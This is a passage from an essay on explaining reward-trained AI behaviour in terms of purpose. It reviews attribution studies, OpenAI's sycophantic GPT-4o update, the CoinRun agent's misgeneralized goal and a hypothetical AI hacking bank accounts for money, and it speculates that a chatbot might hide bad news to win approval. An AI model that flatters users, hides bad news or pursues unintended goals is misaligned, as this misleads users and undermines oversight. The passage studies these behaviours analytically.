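Calling the car self-driving made no detectable difference to how purposeful or how good raters found the explanations. But only the 54 people who wrote the explanations saw different labels, while the raters' questions always referred to a self-driving car. The result therefore suggests that people write about self-driving and ordinary cars in much the same way. It doesn't show that they judge explanations of the two by the same standard.

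The study doesn't help much with the predictions in the table either. Engineers want self-driving cars to stop for pedestrians, so every view predicts that people will accept an explanation that cites a purpose. The participants were also explaining what a car did on one occasion, and "It stopped to let them cross" can be true whatever training gave the car its habit of stopping.

### Has anyone varied the training history?

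No published study seems to have given people different training histories for the same AI behaviour and asked them to explain it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closest, but it varied who chose a harmful action.

In the first study, 50 people read that a user had told an AI system to make money and that the system had done so by hacking bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the system as more of a cause than the user (80 against 42) and as better able to foresee the losses (68 against 38). In the second study, people who read that the user had ordered the hacking rated the user as more of a cause than the system (82 against 62).

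A later study added the developer, who had either ignored worrying test results or never run the tests. People then saw the developer as a major cause and gave the user less of the responsibility than before, but their ratings of the system hardly changed.

These studies show that people's causal judgments respond to details about who decided what. But the stories leave out how training gave the system a tendency to hack banks, so we can't tell whether people would treat a rewarded tendency differently from one that was a by-product of training.

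### From "it earned reward" to "it wants"

If flattery became common because it pleased users, by Wright's rule the model flatters people in order to please them. That doesn't mean the model *wants* to please them, because reward can produce a habit in a system with no goals, or with a different goal, as the CoinRun agent seems to have had. OpenAI had evidence only about rewards and behaviour, but it wrote that the updated GPT-4o "aimed to please the user".

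When students read about lemurs and other animals with useful evolved features, nearly all of them accepted the functional answer, but none accepted that the animal had wanted the feature. This mistake was easy to avoid because wanting larger eyes would not make them grow. It may be harder to avoid when a chatbot flatters someone, because people flatter on purpose, and the chatbot writes fluent sentences and calls itself "I".

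A lemur's hunting would be a fairer comparison. If you ask people why lemurs go out at night, they will probably say "to find bugs", meaning that lemurs want bugs.

Lombrozo and Carey's stories were about features, such as the size of a cave, but people may hear "why does the chatbot flatter me?" as a question about the chatbot's own reasons. If so, they may accept "to please you" even when they know that the flattery was a by-product. All the predictions in the table could then be wrong, because acceptance would be high in every row and training history would make little difference.

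When pollsters ask directly, many people deny that chatbots have intentions. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a September 2025 survey in which 353 American adults answered a question about whether their main AI assistant had intentions. Thirty-seven percent said it probably or definitely did, 47% said it did not, and the rest were unsure. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies, participants rated how far chatbots have minds, intentions, desires and similar capacities. The average rating was 2.39 on a seven-point scale, well below the midpoint.

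People may describe a reward-trained system in terms of goals without believing that it has any. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest this about their own results, noting that we also say a car "doesn't want to start". A researcher who hears someone say that a chatbot wants approval should therefore ask what that person expects it to do next. Someone who means it literally should expect the chatbot to look for other ways to win approval, such as hiding bad news, while someone who means only that it has a habit of flattering has no reason to expect this.

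### Should we use purpose language for these systems?

One argument for purpose language is that it can be true. If training reinforced flattery because people approved of it, "it flatters people because flattery pleases them" states a real cause. Knowing this cause is useful because developers can respond by changing what they reward. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned, among other things, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, a change that a description of the model's billions of parameters would not have suggested.

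Thinking about a system's goals can also help people predict what it will do without knowing how it works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires. Gyevnar and colleagues recommend that designers of autonomous systems consider prioritizing explanations by purpose, because people find them satisfying and because a goal stays the same when the way to reach it changes.

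People can use purpose language without committing to a theory of machine minds. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) makes a similar point about meaning, arguing that a chatbot's words can be meaningful without human-like intentions behind them, as long as the system selects words with the right causal histories and behaves coherently. Critics can then discuss what a chatbot's toxic output means without first deciding whether the chatbot is rational.

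The main argument against functional explanations is that listeners may also infer an intention. *Noosemia* (2025), a paper on why people see intentions in generative AI, attributes a model's output to patterns in its training data and the optimisation process, with no real intention involved. This is a good objection to "it wants to please you", but a weaker one to functional explanations, because an effect such as pleasing users can help to cause a habit through the optimisation process.

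*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that describing a system as having intentions can be useful, but denies that this usefulness is evidence that the system has them. The claim that it has intentions would need separate support.

The choice of words may affect how people judge an AI system and whom they blame for what it does. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people credit language models with different mental capacities when the models are presented as companions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) cites studies in which human-like cues in an interface changed how accurate or risky people judged a system to be. Carro and Lagnado cite a study in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the humans involved less accountable.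 Saying "GPT-4o wanted to please people" might therefore draw attention away from OpenAI's choice of reward signals and its decision to release the update.

The explanation "It flatters people because flattery earned approval in training" avoids most of these problems because it names the effect and the process without suggesting that the model wants anything. It is appropriate only when there is evidence that approval selected the flattery. OpenAI's account makes that selection likely but doesn't establish it.

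Some systems, such as the CoinRun agent, act as though they have goals we would not expect from their rewards alone. Naming the apparent goal helps us predict what they will do, so it would still be a mistake to avoid talking about goals altogether.
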